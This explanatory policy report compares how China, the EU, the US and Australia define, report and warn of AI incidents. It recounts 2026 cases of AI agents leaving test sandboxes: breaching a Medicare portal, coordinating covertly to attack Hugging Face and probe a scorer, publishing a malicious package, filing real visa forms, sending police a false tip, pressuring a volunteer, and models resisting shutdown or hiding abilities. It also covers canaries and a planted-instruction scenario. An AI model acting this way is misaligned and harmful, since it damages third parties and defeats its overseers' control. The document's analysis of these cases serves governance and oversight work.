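# How countries warn of, report and respond to AI incidents: China, the United States, the European Union and others

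## How a country learns of an AI failure and acts on it

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaches a limit set for it. Governments prepare for incidents with reporting laws, voluntary agreements, early-warning work and emergency powers, nearly all of them recent. China introduced its first reporting duties for AI services in 2022. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and in 2025 California passed a law on the most advanced models. The US federal government began designing a reporting process for AI developers in October 2026, after AI agents strayed out of tests and into other organisations' computers that summer.

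A government is rarely the first to learn of an AI failure. The company that built the system usually holds the logs, the victim may be in another country, and the authority with the power to act may be the last to find out. Australia experienced all of this in 2026.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, was training and testing an internal model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to the company's account, relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, and it should have used published statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline that draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages, shows that early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in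 California), the model tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics institute. It then got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

Nobody in Australia noticed the Medicare breach. OpenAI discovered it only after its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July led it to review old training runs. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, the company emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff began work on the email about 36 hours after it arrived. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness, rated the incident "low" in impact, informed the country's cyber intelligence agency and took the portal offline. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's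 AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September.

The 84 days reported in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from the breach to the email. OpenAI took up to 55 of those days to discover the breach, then at least 29 more to tell Australia. Better monitoring would have shortened the first delay, but only a duty to report or a different company policy would have shortened the second. Another nine days then passed inside the Australian government, a delay that no obligation on OpenAI could have shortened. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also look at why the government's systems had missed the intrusion.

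The first notice was also wrong about credentials, which matter to a victim. In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed any, but the later statement in IT-Online includes credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, went to Sydney a week later to apologise again. He told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). That seems right, provided the company keeps correcting what it first sent.

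### From warning to learning

Handling AI failures takes seven steps: monitoring and warning, detection, reporting, assessment, response, investigation, and learning. Each has its own requirements, but they overlap in practice. For example, a competent operator cuts an agent's network access before anyone writes a report.

Monitoring and warning come before any harm. They require people who can see what new models can do, and a channel to whoever is at risk. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes this continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society from incident reports. An incident report is a formal notice to a designated authority about one qualifying event. Methods for monitoring models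 after release are still limited, and in a March report on three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) recorded repeated calls for more guidance on them.

Detecting an AI failure depends on keeping logs and having someone read them. After models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, broke into outside systems during tests, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked whether anyone had collected the test environments' network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide tip in July. The company found it in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Nearly all the delay was in detection. One remedy is the canary, a decoy that an operator places outside an agent's permitted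 area so that any contact with it shows the agent has left that area. NIST and two US security agencies recommended canaries in voluntary guidance in October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

A reporting system needs a definition of what to report, a deadline and a recipient who will read the reports. Services Australia's inbox was open to anyone, and it attracted hoaxes. Assessing reports requires people who understand AI as well as computer security. The "low" rating for the Medicare breach was defensible given the data at stake, which was mostly aggregate statistics, but it did not reflect the most unusual feature of the case, that no human attacker had chosen the target. The agency's security chief told a ministerial staffer that he had not yet contacted the AI Safety Institute because his team had concentrated on verifying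 and containing a cyber incident.

Responding to an AI incident requires the technical means to stop a system and the legal authority to use them. Australia could take its own portal offline, but it had no way to stop a training run in the United States. Stopping an agent is technically hard because it may have access to many tools and connected services, and isolating one machine leaves the others open. Participants at NIST's workshop raised this problem, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they wanted more attention to revoking an agent's credentials. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, assumes that "incidents are inevitable" and so emphasizes an operator's ability to observe and contain a system. An operator who cannot tell how far a problem has spread may have to shut everything down.

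Investigators need evidence, but they cannot count on reproducing an AI failure because the same system may behave differently under similar conditions. The October guidance therefore advises preserving the model and its test environment as far as the inquiry requires. The last step is to learn from the failure, and this step fails if the findings stay with the company that made the mistake.

### Technical terms

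A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Legislators need a more precise test, so they have settled on a training-compute threshold, which is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. This test is attractive because a developer can calculate the number before anyone has tested the model, but the number is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is.

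An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools, such as a web browser or a command line, with limited human supervision. Developers try agents out in a sandbox, a test environment that is supposed to keep their actions away from the real world. The separation can fail in mundane ways. One Anthropic model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form; when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that. In other Anthropic tests the machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, while the models had instructions describing an offline simulation, as the co-founder of the security company Mitiga recounts in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

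A developer releases a model with open weights when it publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run a copy. After that, no single company holds the logs of its use, and nobody can recall the copies. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 this way in June 2026, and the US government's testing centre has since assessed it, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

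Laws give different duties to the developer, which trains a model, and the deployer, such as a bank or hospital, which puts it to use. In the Medicare case, OpenAI developed the model and also ran the agent. Services Australia was neither developer nor deployer, and this division leaves out organisations in its position. Mitiga's co-founder sells security services to such organisations, but he is right to complain that the October guidance has the same gap. It advises the laboratories and offers little to those their agents hit.

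### Who receives the warning

Seven bodies appear repeatedly in the laws and cases of China, the EU and the United States. Two of their names reflect the Trump administration's use of "super intelligence" as its official term for AI since 29 September 2026.

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | China's main internet and AI regulator; it writes rules for AI services and takes reports from providers |
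| Ministry of State Security | China's civilian intelligence service; it also publishes security warnings for the general public |
| EU AI Office | A European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models |
| National market surveillance authorities | Agencies in each EU country that police products on the market, including high-risk AI systems |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | The state's disaster agency, which receives frontier developers' reports under SB 53 |
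| Super Intelligence Force | A White House task force of October 2026 that coordinates federal AI policy |
| CAISSI | NIST's AI centre, which took this name in 2026; it tests models under voluntary agreements with developers |

Their powers differ more than the table shows. The CAC, a regulator, can give orders to companies, whereas CAISSI depends on their consent. NIST also tasks CAISSI with assessing adversaries' AI systems and working for US dominance of international standards. The president's announcement of the Super Intelligence Force gave no indication of its authority, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* pointed out.

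### Older models and the position in 2024

Lawmakers took most of their ideas from other industries. In US aviation, pilots and mechanics can confidentially report close calls to NASA, which does not regulate them, and they typically get limited immunity for doing so. Convergence Analysis (2024) says this scheme played a large part in reducing deaths. EU law on medical devices already required manufacturers to report "serious incidents", the term the AI Act now uses. In cybersecurity, the United States relied for years on voluntary sharing, and companies were often unsure what they were allowed to share. Congress ordered mandatory reporting for critical infrastructure in 2022.

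*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), surveyed what five governments had done about AI by March 2024. The survey is now a historical record. At the time, only China had binding rules in effect. The EU, Brazil and Canada had proposals that would each require certain companies to report serious harm to an authority. The United States had voluntary guidelines and an executive order covering a few sectors, and the guidelines named no outside body to receive reports.

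China's lead was limited in scope because its 2022 and 2023 rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI were mainly about content. Under the generative AI measures, a provider that discovers illegal material must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Dixon and Frase warned that a duty tied to illegal activity could miss technical weaknesses and attacks on the AI system itself. Of the five, only China gave the public a way to complain.

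They argued for combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, with an independent board to investigate the worst cases. Their best evidence for mandatory reporting came from hospitals. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary scheme collected 176 from the state over a similar period. Part of the gap must be because the voluntary scheme covered only death and severe or permanent harm, but that probably doesn't explain all of it. The evidence that reporting reduces errors is weaker. New York used its data to write new protocols against operating on the wrong patient or body part, and such errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, a small change over a single year.

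The survey also shows what people considered an AI incident at the time. Its examples, which include a chatbot that gave harmful dieting advice and crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, all involve products in public use. Convergence Analysis went further and defined incident reporting as documenting problems that arise from deployment. The two main public databases relied on people submitting press articles, which works when the harm happens in public. But the press can't report what an unreleased model does in a laboratory's test run until the laboratory discloses it.

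### New laws, then the break-ins

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. In April 2025, at a study session of the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top leadership body, Xi Jinping called for AI risk warning and emergency response alongside technological self-reliance. That September, California enacted SB 53, which requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.

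On 30 July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations (PBS, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute revealed that agents using an Anthropic model had targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. One reportedly tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing it. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) cited the British findings in an oversight letter to Anthropic six days later. By October four laboratories had disclosed roughly 30 such cases. A TechRadar writer, using his own tally, puts the true number above 80.

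The US government first responded with a voluntary accord. Six technology companies signed the one-page document at the White House on 29 September, promising internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as a light regulatory approach. On 4 October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Within days Anthropic's visa applications became public, and the task force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design the process. NIST and the security agencies published their guidance on 16 October.

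Clayton said the next day that the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). The task force has 120 days from its creation to send the president its recommendations, so they are due at the start of February 2027.

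## What counts as an AI incident

Anyone writing a reporting duty must first decide which events it covers. Five definitions matter most for comparing China, the EU and the United States. Their drafters had different problems in mind, from a power cut to a model that deceives its developers. An AI agent that hacks a company to score higher on a test is fairly clearly an incident under two of the five definitions. Under the other three, whether it counts depends on the damage or is open to argument.

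### The five definitions

The widest definition binds nobody. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, published it in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* in May 2024. An AI incident is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of a listed kind. The list covers:

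- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard has the same elements, except that the harm has not happened and the event "could plausibly lead" to it. The OECD sets no minimum amount of harm for either term, though it has separate terms for serious incidents and for disasters.

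The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident". Article 3(49), which has applied since February 2025, defines it as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This is close to the OECD's list with "serious" added, except that, as worded, any infringement of the fundamental rights obligations is enough. The definition has no counterpart to the OECD's "hazard", so it excludes a case where a system nearly kills someone but causes none of these harms.

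California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers only frontier models. A critical safety incident is any one of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to elicit such deception do not count.

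A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Serious injuries count toward the threshold, though people often shorten it to 50 deaths. The model must also have done at least one of the following: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. So only the deception clause can apply before anyone has suffered harm.

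The newest definition is in voluntary guidance issued on 16 October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether or not anyone is harmed. Those limits may be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the task or ensure human oversight. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The agencies' examples extend well beyond hacking to agents contacting outsiders, making payments or operating machinery without authority.

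China's nearest binding equivalent is the measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which the CAC issued in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 November that year. Their 14 articles, as translated in CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, never mention AI. In official answers to the press, which appear in Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问*, the CAC defines a cybersecurity incident as one that harms networks and information systems, or the data and business applications in them, and has a negative effect on the state, society or the economy. The cause can be human action, an attack, a vulnerability, a defect in hardware or software, or force majeure.

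An annex then sorts incidents into four grades. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) gives it in English, and meeting any one criterion is generally enough to put an incident in that grade. These are the main numerical ones:

| Criterion | Particularly major | Major | Relatively large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government or key news website down | 24 hours | 6 hours | 2 hours |
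| Critical information infrastructure wholly interrupted | 6 hours | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| Its main functions interrupted | 24 hours | 3 hours | 30 minutes |
| Utilities, transport, medical care or other daily needs disrupted | 50% of a province's people, or 10 million | 50% of a prefecture's people, or 1 million | 30% of a prefecture's people, or 100,000 |
| Personal information leaked | 100 million people | 10 million people | 1 million people |
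| Direct economic loss | 100 million yuan | 20 million yuan | 5 million yuan |
| Views of illegal content placed on a hacked site | 1 million | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The fourth grade, general, covers all smaller incidents. The upper three also have open-ended criteria, such as leaks of important data that threaten national security, so an official can give an incident a higher grade even if it meets none of these numerical thresholds. Translations differ on how many people's daily lives must be disrupted for an incident to be graded "major". Morgan Lewis gives 10 million, the same as for the grade above, while AnJie Broad's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2025) gives 1 million. The smaller figure is almost certainly right, because it fits the tenfold steps between grades.

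Operators must report the upper three grades. AnJie Broad advises cautious companies to consider reporting general incidents too, because the measures don't explicitly exempt them. Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules* says general incidents don't have to be reported. That seems the better reading, since both the article on reporting and the official reporting website list only the upper three grades. A separate guide from September 2025, described in LexisNexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025), classifies and grades security incidents in generative AI services.

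### What the definitions mix together

The OECD's "hazard" and the American "near miss" are measured from different points, though the terms sound alike. An agent that leaves its sandbox but damages nothing has crossed its operator's limits, so under the American definition it has caused a control incident, not just a near miss. The OECD would class the same event as a hazard at most, because it caused no harm.

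The British test that went wrong in July shows how much definitions of an AI incident differ. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took 19 unauthorised real-world actions across 10 of 122 runs. One agent pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. Under the US guidance, the unauthorised actions were control incidents, at least where they were significant. The OECD would call them hazards, and the EU's definition does not cover them.

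The definitions also differ on whether the AI is the target of an incident or its source. Traditional cybersecurity law covers computers as targets, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. A single event can be both. If a laboratory's AI agent breaks into a company's systems, the laboratory has a control incident and the company has an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Nelson (2026), *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, lists another role, AI as a deceiver, which may help an attacker write better phishing emails or help a defender run a decoy. NIST is considering a split along these lines in its main guide to incident response. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The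 second part is needed because a technically secure system can still do harm by giving a wrong answer.

Only the US guidance makes its definition depend entirely on whether the agent was instructed. The agencies count an action as uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it, so an action that a criminal tricks an agent into taking is not a control incident. The OECD, the EU and the CAC define incidents by their consequences, so a person who deliberately misuses a working system can cause one. California combines the two approaches. Its deception clause covers the model's own conduct, but its list of catastrophic risks includes helping a human build a weapon.

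Definitions also differ in which stages of development and use they cover. The OECD expressly includes development, and SB 53 covers models that their developers have not released. The US guidance is mainly for training and evaluation, though deployers may use it. China's measures apply to whoever owns, manages or provides services through the affected network, whether or not the system that did the damage was under test. The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A laboratory test that accidentally affects the outside world fits neither category well.

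### Four cases from 2026

OpenAI's own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. METR, a US organisation that measures what AI models can do, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

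No agent alerted a researcher. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself*, which evidently describes this case without naming the companies, reports that the developer noticed nothing until one of the targets began tracking the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

People still disagree about what kind of failure this was. According to AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, many AI safety researchers see a crisis of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, while many security practitioners see a company that skipped basic precautions. The essay argues that known control methods would have prevented this attack but may not contain more capable agents. A regulator can classify the event without settling this disagreement, because agents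 crossed their operator's limits on either account.

The second case is a group of incidents in which models entered companies' systems during tests involving outside partners. The three breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July involved three models and misconfigured evaluations going back to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, put a malicious package on PyPI, a public library from which programmers install code, and the package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). TechRadar notes that a security vendor's system was among them. Models from Google and Meta also entered companies' systems during outside tests. Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May.

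The other two cases involved no break-in. In one, an Anthropic model left its practice visa form and filed 20 applications on the State Department's live site. In the other, a different Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company did not notice for 72 days.

The table applies the wording of each definition to the published facts. None of the entries is an official finding. "Disputed" means that the wording supports more than one answer. The China column assumes that the affected network was in China.

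| Case | OECD | EU serious incident | SB 53 critical safety incident | US control incident | China cybersecurity incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | Incident | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Probably; grade depends on the damage |
| Google, Meta and Anthropic models enter companies during outside tests | Incident | Disputed | No | Disputed | Probably; grade depends on the damage |
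| Anthropic model files 20 visa applications | Disputed: hazard or incident | No | No | Yes, if "significant" | No |
| Anthropic model sends police a false homicide tip | Disputed: hazard or incident | Disputed | No | Yes | No |

The break-ins count as OECD incidents if a compromised computer is harmed property, which seems reasonable because someone has to clean it up. The visa forms and the police tip count only if wasting officials' time is harm to a community. If it isn't, the tip is still a hazard, because a false accusation of homicide could plausibly do great harm to the person accused.

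Whether the break-ins meet the EU's definition depends on how serious the damage was and whether the exclusion for testing applies. Access to personal data could make the damage count as serious, because a breach of data protection law may be an infringement of fundamental rights. The police tip could qualify on the same ground if it led to the violation of a real person's rights.

Whether the Hugging Face incident is reportable under SB 53 is harder to determine. No published account mentions an injury, so the incident would have to qualify under the deception clause. Agents that coordinate on an unsanctioned board are arguably subverting their developer's monitoring, but the clause also requires that they used deceptive techniques against the developer and that the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. National Law Review reports that the head of one leading laboratory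 warned that a more capable swarm with similar faults could have caused catastrophic harm. The warning gives limited support to the case for reporting, because no such swarm existed in July.

The most interesting disagreement is over Anthropic's tests, because the models' instructions described an offline simulation. If an operator tells a model to attack a simulated company but leaves it connected to a real one, the model has arguably done what it was told, so it took no uninstructed action. But the agencies list exploiting weaknesses introduced by human error as an example of a control incident, and they count implicit limits as well as explicit ones. No operator meant to permit attacks on real companies, so such attacks broke an implicit limit. This second reading is better, if only because the first would let a laboratory's own mistake exclude the event from the definition.

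### Three harder examples

Suppose a firm's AI agent reads a web page on which a criminal has planted an instruction, and then sends the firm's customer records to the criminal. The agencies deliberately exclude this case from control incidents, since they treat an action produced by a planted instruction as instructed. SB 53 does not cover it either, unless the theft injures people on a large scale. The OECD's definition covers it, and so does the EU's if the leak infringes data protection rights. China's definition covers it regardless of the cause, although the firm would have to report the leak only if it reached one of the upper three grades.

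Mitiga's co-founder complains in TechRadar that the US definition creates a blind spot by leaving out hijacked agents. The agencies have a reason to exclude them, since a hijacked agent calls for a different investigation and different repairs from one that strays on its own. But in the first hours an operator sees only that records have left its systems, and it may take weeks of reading logs to learn whether anyone planted an instruction. That makes the definition hard to apply when the report is due.

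Suppose a welfare office screens applications with a model that wrongly rejects slightly too many people from one ethnic group. Each rejection looks ordinary, but after three years thousands of families have gone without money. The US, Chinese and Californian definitions don't cover this case, because no agent has exceeded its instructions, no network has been damaged and no single incident has occurred. The OECD definition does, because it includes circumstances and series of events. The EU definition can also cover it, since discrimination infringes fundamental rights, but it is unclear when the office's reporting deadline would start to run, because someone would have to compare thousands of decisions to find the discrimination.

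In a last hypothetical case, an extortionist downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. A patient dies, and nobody ever identifies the extortionist. The event meets the OECD's definition and the EU's, but the EU's duty to report falls on companies that provide or deploy AI. Here the developer doesn't know about the attack, and the extortionist won't report it. The event isn't a control incident, because a human directed the attack. SB 53 would apply only if more than 50 people were killed or seriously injured, or the damage reached $1 billion. Even then, its cyberattack clause covers only cases where the model acted without meaningful human oversight.

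China's measures do better because they require the hospital, as the network's operator, to report a large enough disruption even if it doesn't know who attacked it or what tools the attacker used. The authorities might therefore never learn that AI was involved. In AnJie Broad's translation, the official form has fields for the type of incident and its suspected cause but none for AI.

### Narrow or wide

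The usual argument for a narrow definition is that officials have limited time, and trivial reports would bury the important ones. A narrow definition is also fairer when the law penalizes companies for failing to report. A company can tell whether someone has died much more easily than it can decide whether an odd event in a training run "could plausibly lead" to harm. Faced with the vaguer test, companies worried about penalties will either report every such event or find reasons to report none.

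Judging by the 2026 figures, a small office could read every report of an incident that affects an outside party. According to TechRadar, about half of the roughly 30 cases that laboratories had disclosed by October did so. That makes about 15 reports in some three months, or 40 if the writer's higher tally is right and the proportion holds.

Laboratories should keep their own records of near misses, but requiring them to report each one to a government within days would waste everyone's time. The British result of 10 runs in 122 came from tests with internet access and some safeguards switched off, and Eurasia Review rightly warns against treating it as a failure rate for ordinary products. But even a hundredth of that rate would produce about 80 events in every 100,000 runs.

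A definition as narrow as SB 53's has a worse problem. It would have required no report on three of the four cases above, and perhaps none on the fourth, in a year when AI agents broke into several companies. Its threshold also means that luck can decide whether an incident must be reported. The package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems and injured no one that we know of, but that depended largely on who happened to install it.

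China's measures suggest a solution, because the CAC defines incidents broadly and then uses grades to decide which ones operators must report. The US guidance also recommends that laboratories score the severity of events. But China's existing criteria would suit AI agents poorly because they measure hours of outage, leaked records and losses in yuan. A useful scale for agents would also include whether the agent reached an outsider, whether it got around its monitors and how long it acted before anyone noticed. The Philadelphia tip would score near zero on China's scale but close to the top of one that included detection, because 72 days passed before anyone noticed it.

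## Warning of risks before harm occurs

A risk warning, unlike an incident report, concerns harm that may happen rather than an event that already has. Warnings are based on monitoring or tests, so even a careful and honest sender can be wrong. For example, in August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to researchers cited in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. This gives anyone who runs the model a reason to check their own sandbox, but the test can't show whether Kimi K3 will escape that sandbox or what it would do afterwards.

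This uncertainty makes warnings hard to write into law. The deadline for an incident report can start when a company discovers the event, but a suspicion may grow over weeks, with no clear point at which to start a deadline. It is also easier to punish a company for hiding a break-in than for failing to predict one.

A working alert system needs someone watching for risks, a rule for when to raise the alarm, and a recipient who can act on it. By that test, China, the EU and the United States have few working alert systems for AI, although they have many documents calling for them.

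### China

Since Xi Jinping called for AI risk warning in April 2025, Chinese authorities have produced or begun at least seven related measures.

| Measure | Status in October 2026 | Does it create a working alert system? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Guidance of September 2025; version 3.0 followed in September 2026 | No; version 3.0 calls for one |
| Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law | Binding; in force since 1 January 2026 | No; it commits the state to monitoring in general terms |
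| Policy on AI agents | Policy document of 8 May 2026 | No; it asks developers to detect problems themselves |
| Mandatory safety standard for AI agents | In drafting | Not yet |
| Clean-up campaign | Enforcement drive announced in April 2026 for four months | Partly, mainly for content and unregistered services |
| The CAC's list of five risks | Official statement of 1 September 2026 | No; it is a general warning |
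| Supervision platform | Proposal by the state security minister, September 2026 | No; he calls for one |

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, which works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Version 2.0, published on 15 September 2025, mainly added principles for grading risks and a finer classification of them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. It also sharpened a scenario from the first edition. In that scenario, as Outlook India reports citing Reuters, AI makes an unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power.

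The committee released version 3.0 a year later, on 14 September 2026, according to the state news site 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). One principle of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is to promote a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, so that AI always stays under human control. The new version also covers reported cases of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test into real outside systems to improve their scores. The committee adds that, in serious cases, agents could cause widespread cybersecurity incidents without warning.

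None of this binds companies. In a state television interview carried in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that regulators can still measure companies against the framework. That gives companies a reason to follow it, but failing to warn of a risk is not an offence under the framework.

Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacked routine professional testing for poisoned training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of safety guardrails. An alert system needs such tests, so his remark is good evidence that China did not have a complete system in September 2026.

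Article 20 of China's Cybersecurity Law is binding but very general. Its first paragraph, as translated by Cowhig (2026) in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen "risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision". The paragraph names no agency to do the monitoring and sets no threshold for an alert. An older chapter of the law provides for monitoring and early warning in network security as a whole. That chapter can help when an AI agent attacks a network, but it predates such agents by years.

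The May policy on AI agents is closer to the problems of 2026. The CAC issued it with the economic planning agency and the industry ministry, and named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers are to improve their ability to detect improper behaviour by an agent, intervene, block it and recover from it. Users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own and keep the final say. Outlook India calls these requirements "rules", but *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, written by lawyers and published on Mondaq, classes the document as a policy. Each company would do the monitoring internally. That is a sensible place to begin because the developer has the logs, but an authority would still need some way to learn the results.

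A mandatory standard, unlike the voluntary framework, could supply that link. China has begun drafting one for the safety of AI agents, and Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the world's first of its kind. The draft is unfinished, so it is not yet clear whether companies will have to alert anyone.

The clean-up campaign is the only measure already being carried out. The CAC announced the four-month, two-phase campaign on 30 April 2026, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦就AI應用亂象開展四個月整治行動，關注AI數據投毒等問題* (2026). The first phase targeted unregistered models, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated material. The second targets disinformation, impersonation, harm to minors and similar abuses.

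On 6 July the CAC published results for the first phase. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* reports that the authorities had removed more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. They had also deleted over 6 million pieces of illegal or harmful information, suspended more than 26,000 accounts, and taken down 1,300 product listings and nine open-source datasets. According to its own account in 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), the CAC opened a dedicated channel for public complaints. Beijing's regulators combined platforms' self-checks with routine patrols and technical screening, and Zhejiang's organised frequent retesting of models.

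China can monitor AI services on a large scale and act on what it finds, but the campaign mostly finds material that is already online. Some of this work still prevents harm, since a poisoned dataset that officials take down can't corrupt the next model. But if an AI agent departs from its instructions during a laboratory's internal test, these channels would probably not detect it unless someone at the company reported it. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea that Anthropic has advocated, according to The Standard. The CAC's account also omits how many complaints it received and how many proved unfounded, so outsiders can't judge the system's accuracy.

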